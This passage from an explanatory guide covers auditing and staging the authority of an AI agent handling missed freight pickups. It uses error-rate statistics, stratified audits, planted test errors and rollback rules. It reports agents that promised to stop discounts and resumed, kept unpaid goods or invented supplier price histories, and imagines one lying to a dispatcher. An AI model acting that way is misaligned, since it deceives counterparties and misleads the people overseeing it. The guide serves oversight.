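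A count of completed sales would have made the cubes look like a success. Cost per case would have exposed the problem at the first sale, if someone had compared the price with the purchase cost. An audit of a few customer messages would probably have found the false payment account. After an employee questioned the discount codes, the agent said it would stop offering them but offered them again within days, so someone has to check that a correction lasts.

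In phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could always see what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, and it could collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve purchases, because the agent had no way to pay for them. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. But it also used newer models, and its staff had grown tired of haggling, so it's unclear how much each factor contributed.

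Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, partly to stop the first from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the whole price of a sale. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The total value of discounts, refunds, credits and gifts per order would have been a better measure than discounts alone. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses, which is a good reason not to rely on a copy of the freight agent to audit it.

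*The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental* (Brooks, 2026) describes a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026, where an agent based on Google's Gemini ordered supplies. The agent sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes missed the bakeries' daily deadlines, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 6,000 napkins. Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of the limited text it could process at one time. Tracking the share of orders placed before the cut-off would have revealed the missed deadlines, and comparing each order with stock and recent purchases would have caught the napkin order.

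Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the café's staff put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". One order was for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. An informal audit like this is a good source of examples but can't give an error rate, because nobody displays the ordinary mistakes or counts the sensible orders.

Running costs matter too. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days model charges equalled or exceeded takings. A freight agent's model charges are probably small compared with a $40 mistake, but they can grow if the agent calls a dispatcher five times about the same load.

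### Estimating silent errors

Few silent errors lead to prompt complaints, so the broker has to check cases that nobody reviewed. Software should choose these cases at random, because clerks would tend to pick calls that sound odd or are quick to check.

Suppose the broker audits 50 of the 900 unreviewed cases each day and finds 8 errors in 250 after a week. The estimated error rate is 3.2%, but another sample of 250 would probably give a different number. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed error rate, n for the number of audited cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is:

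**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

In this example, the error rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 6.2%, or about 15 to 56 silent errors a day. The real figure is 30 a day, but the broker doesn't know that. With one week's audit, the broker can rule out a rate of 10%, the point at which reviewing these cases would become worthwhile, but can't tell a good week from a mediocre one.

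Showing that errors are rare takes more checking. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. The broker can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% after auditing about 300 cases and finding no errors. If it finds one error, it needs 473 cases in total. A good agent can easily fail the 299-case test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through it without an error.

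The agent in the example can't pass the 1% test because its true error rate is 3.3%, but it doesn't need to pass at an escalation threshold of 90%. The 1% test suits shipments on which a mistake costs $400.

Auditors can miss errors, so an audit may undercount them. Auditors should wait for the next day's terminal scans, then decide what the right action was before they see what the agent did. If they still notice only 80% of the errors and find 8, the true number is about 10. Having a second person repeat some of the audits gives a rough estimate of how many errors the first auditor misses.

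The sample must also include cases where the agent did nothing. At a San Francisco shop run by Andon Labs, an agent called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal. But an audit of only those warnings would have missed any late shifts that Luna ignored. The broker should draw its sample from all shipments that lack a confirmation, not from the agent's log of actions.

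An agent can also get a good result through bad conduct. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Sol made an average of $14,428, the second-highest result of any model, but it kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers. A freight agent might get a truck by falsely telling a dispatcher that another carrier had offered a lower price. The terminal scan would show a successful pickup, so auditors also need to listen to some calls to check for false statements.

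### Sampling more heavily where errors cost more

A plain random sample may consist mostly of cases where a mistake costs little. Suppose that 90 of the 900 cases belong to customers for whom a mistake costs $400 instead of $40. A sample of 50 would include about five of them. If the two groups have similar error rates, dividing the sample in proportion to each group's number of cases times its cost per mistake gives the most precise estimate of the total cost of errors. The ratio here is 90 × $400 to 810 × $40, or about 26 audits a day for the $400 group and 24 for the $40 group.

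The broker then has to weight the results by the real number of cases in each group. Suppose that after ten days it has found 13 errors in 260 cases for important customers (5%) and 6 in 240 cases for others (2.5%). Dividing 19 errors by 500 audits gives 3.8%, which is too high because important customers make up 52% of the sample but only 10% of real cases. The correct rate is 10% × 5% + 90% × 2.5%, or 2.75%. Errors cost about $1,800 a day for the important customers and $810 for all the others, so the broker knows to start with the important customers.

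The broker can use the same method with warning signs, auditing more of the calls that had poor sound or the pickups that lack a terminal scan. But it must still audit some cases at random in every group, because an agent that misunderstands a clear call gives no warning sign.

### Planting known errors

The broker can test whether reviewers are catching mistakes by adding cases with known answers to their queue, since auditing unreviewed cases doesn't show this. The silent errors found in audits make good test cases because they are mistakes the agent actually makes. The software presents an old case as if it were new, with the agent's original wrong proposal, and records whether the reviewer rejects that proposal.

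Some planted proposals should be right, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The software must block any action on a planted case and tell the reviewer it was a test as soon as they decide or try to phone the carrier, so that nobody questions a dispatcher about last month's freight. It should stop planting cases when the queue is long.

With two planted errors a day, the broker has 60 results after 30 working days. If reviewers catch 45, the catch rate is 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 63% to 84%. At that rate, reviewers would miss seven or eight of the 30 wrong proposals in the daily queue, at a cost of about $300. Sixty results are enough to judge the queue's design but not to rank individual reviewers.

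Planting errors too often can make reviewers' test results better than their everyday performance. At a gate where only 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, frequent tests would make errors more common and could keep reviewers unusually alert. Among escalated cases, 30% of proposals are already wrong, so two more hardly change the work. The broker should tell staff that the tests exist and shouldn't use them for discipline, since reviewers who fear a trap may spend fifteen minutes on every easy case.

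### From shadow running to wider authority

In shadow running, the agent makes decisions but doesn't act on them. Clerks do the work as before, and someone compares the agent's decisions with what happened. Clerks make mistakes too, so their choices aren't a reliable standard for judging the agent. A phone agent can't ring the same dispatcher alongside the clerk, so it has to work from the clerk's calls. Shadow running can therefore test how the agent interprets an answer but not whether it asks a good follow-up question, which is why the first live calls need close checking.

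The table gives one possible set of stages for the example. "Errors" means wrong actions in audited cases that the agent completed alone, or would have completed alone during shadow running.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Decide, with clerks acting | At most 12 errors in 250 cases over two weeks | Not applicable |
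| Limited release | Complete 50 cases a day for a few carriers; staff audit all of them | At most 12 errors in 250 cases, and reviewers decide 95% of escalations before the cut-off | 6 errors in a day |
| Wider release | Complete 300 cases a day; staff audit 50 | At most 40 errors in 1,000 cases over four weeks | 6 errors in a day or 15 in a week |
| Full release | Complete every case that the escalation rule leaves to it; staff audit 50 a day | Any new type of action starts again in shadow running | 6 errors in a day or 15 in a week |

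The limit of 12 errors in 250 cases allows for chance variation. An agent with a true error rate of 3.3% would pass about nine times in ten, while one with a rate of 6.7% (60 errors in 900 cases) would pass about one time in seven. With a limit of 8, the first agent would fail almost half the time.

The conditions for moving back need the same care. If the agent is moved back after six errors in a day's 50 audits, a steady error rate of 3.3% would trigger the rule by chance about once in 160 working days. If the error rate tripled to 10%, the rule would take two or three days to respond on average. It would take much longer to detect a doubling, so a weekly limit of 15 errors in 250 audits helps. The agent would reach that limit by chance about once a year at the normal rate, but in about seven weeks out of ten at double the rate.

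Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen, such as a booking above its authority limit or a promise it had no right to make, because a single case shows that a control has failed.

Returning the agent to a lower limit is difficult once it does most of the work. Cutting its load from 900 cases a day to 300 would leave 600 for people, which is 80 hours of work. The quickest remedy for a fault is usually to restore the last version that passed its tests. If the cause is outside the agent, such as a carrier's new phone menu, the broker can take only that carrier's shipments away from it. Staff also have to find and correct the records that a faulty version made, so each record should include the model and prompt versions.

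The broker should practise all of this before it needs it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, where a bad change can cut off thousands of users. It found 13 evaluated systems, eight of which could only read information. None of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, making it and undoing it. The survey recommends setting out the permitted tools, required evidence, checks, spending limits and rollback duties for each level of autonomy. For the missed-pickup agent, the broker could put these on one page per stage.

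Rolling out a system in stages also limits how many sites are disrupted if the company abandons it. Starbucks scrapped an AI tool for counting stock after a full national rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*). A company that does this has to change the routine at every site twice, once to adopt the tool and again to remove it.

### Changes that call for a new test

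An agent that passed in March may be a different agent in June, or may be doing a different job.

| Change | What could go wrong | New test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, including a supplier's update | Accuracy, confidence and escalation can all change | Replay old cases, then start again at shadow running |
| New prompt, tool or escalation threshold | A fix for one case can spoil others | Replay old cases, then a week of limited release |
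| New customer or carrier | Unfamiliar docks, terms and ways of speaking | Limited release for that customer or carrier |
| New season | Closed docks, full trucks and temporary staff | Double the audit sample for the first two weeks |

A newer model isn't always better at a given job. In Andon Labs' simulated shop, Claude Opus 5.5 made an average of $9,235, while the older Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. Those averages come from only six runs per model, so luck may explain part of the gap. Models also differ widely in how readily they escalate, so even a more accurate one can send reviewers more cases than they can handle, or none at all. The broker should ask its supplier for a fixed model version, or at least notice of each update.

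Replaying old cases takes little work because the answers are already known. Suppose the broker runs the old and new versions on the same 300 cases. Only the cases where exactly one version is right help to choose between them. If there are 20 of these and the new version is wrong in 14, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad for it about 6% of the time. That is a good reason to read the 14 cases before going further, though it doesn't prove the new version is worse. The set also needs fresh cases each month, or people will keep adjusting the prompt until it suits those 300 cases but few others.

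A season is harder to replay because the carriers and their staff may have changed since last year, although last December's calls can still show how the agent interprets "we're closed till the second". Limited tests in a quiet month are also weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas, so an agent that reached full release in September has not yet been tested in a peak season.

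### Reviewers over months and years

Reviewers change too, and there is little research on how. Bilal and colleagues' survey covers work published up to 28 August 2026. Of its 185 sources, 28 directly evaluated language-model systems for running networks or computer services. None of the 28 was mainly a long-term study of human factors (how people's attention, skill and trust hold up as they work with the system). Bilal and colleagues gave each source one main topic, so some of the 28 may partly cover human factors, and companies may have unpublished results.

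The field trials closest to the freight example also do not show whether a broker's reviewers who catch 75% of mistakes in their first month will still do so in their second year. Alibaba's packing experiment and the Taobao trial each lasted less than three weeks, and the year-long car-parts trial measured profit, not how carefully the buyers checked the software.

A broker can check whether its own reviewers are catching fewer errors over time if it keeps the planted errors equally difficult. Planting two a day gives about 125 results a quarter, enough for a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60% to stand out from chance. The broker should track reviewers who stayed throughout separately from new ones, since turnover can lower the average even if nobody's attention has slipped. If the reviewers who stayed are getting worse, it can shorten their turns on the queue or give them more routine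 calls. Until the catch rate recovers, the broker should use the reviewers' new error rate to set the escalation threshold.
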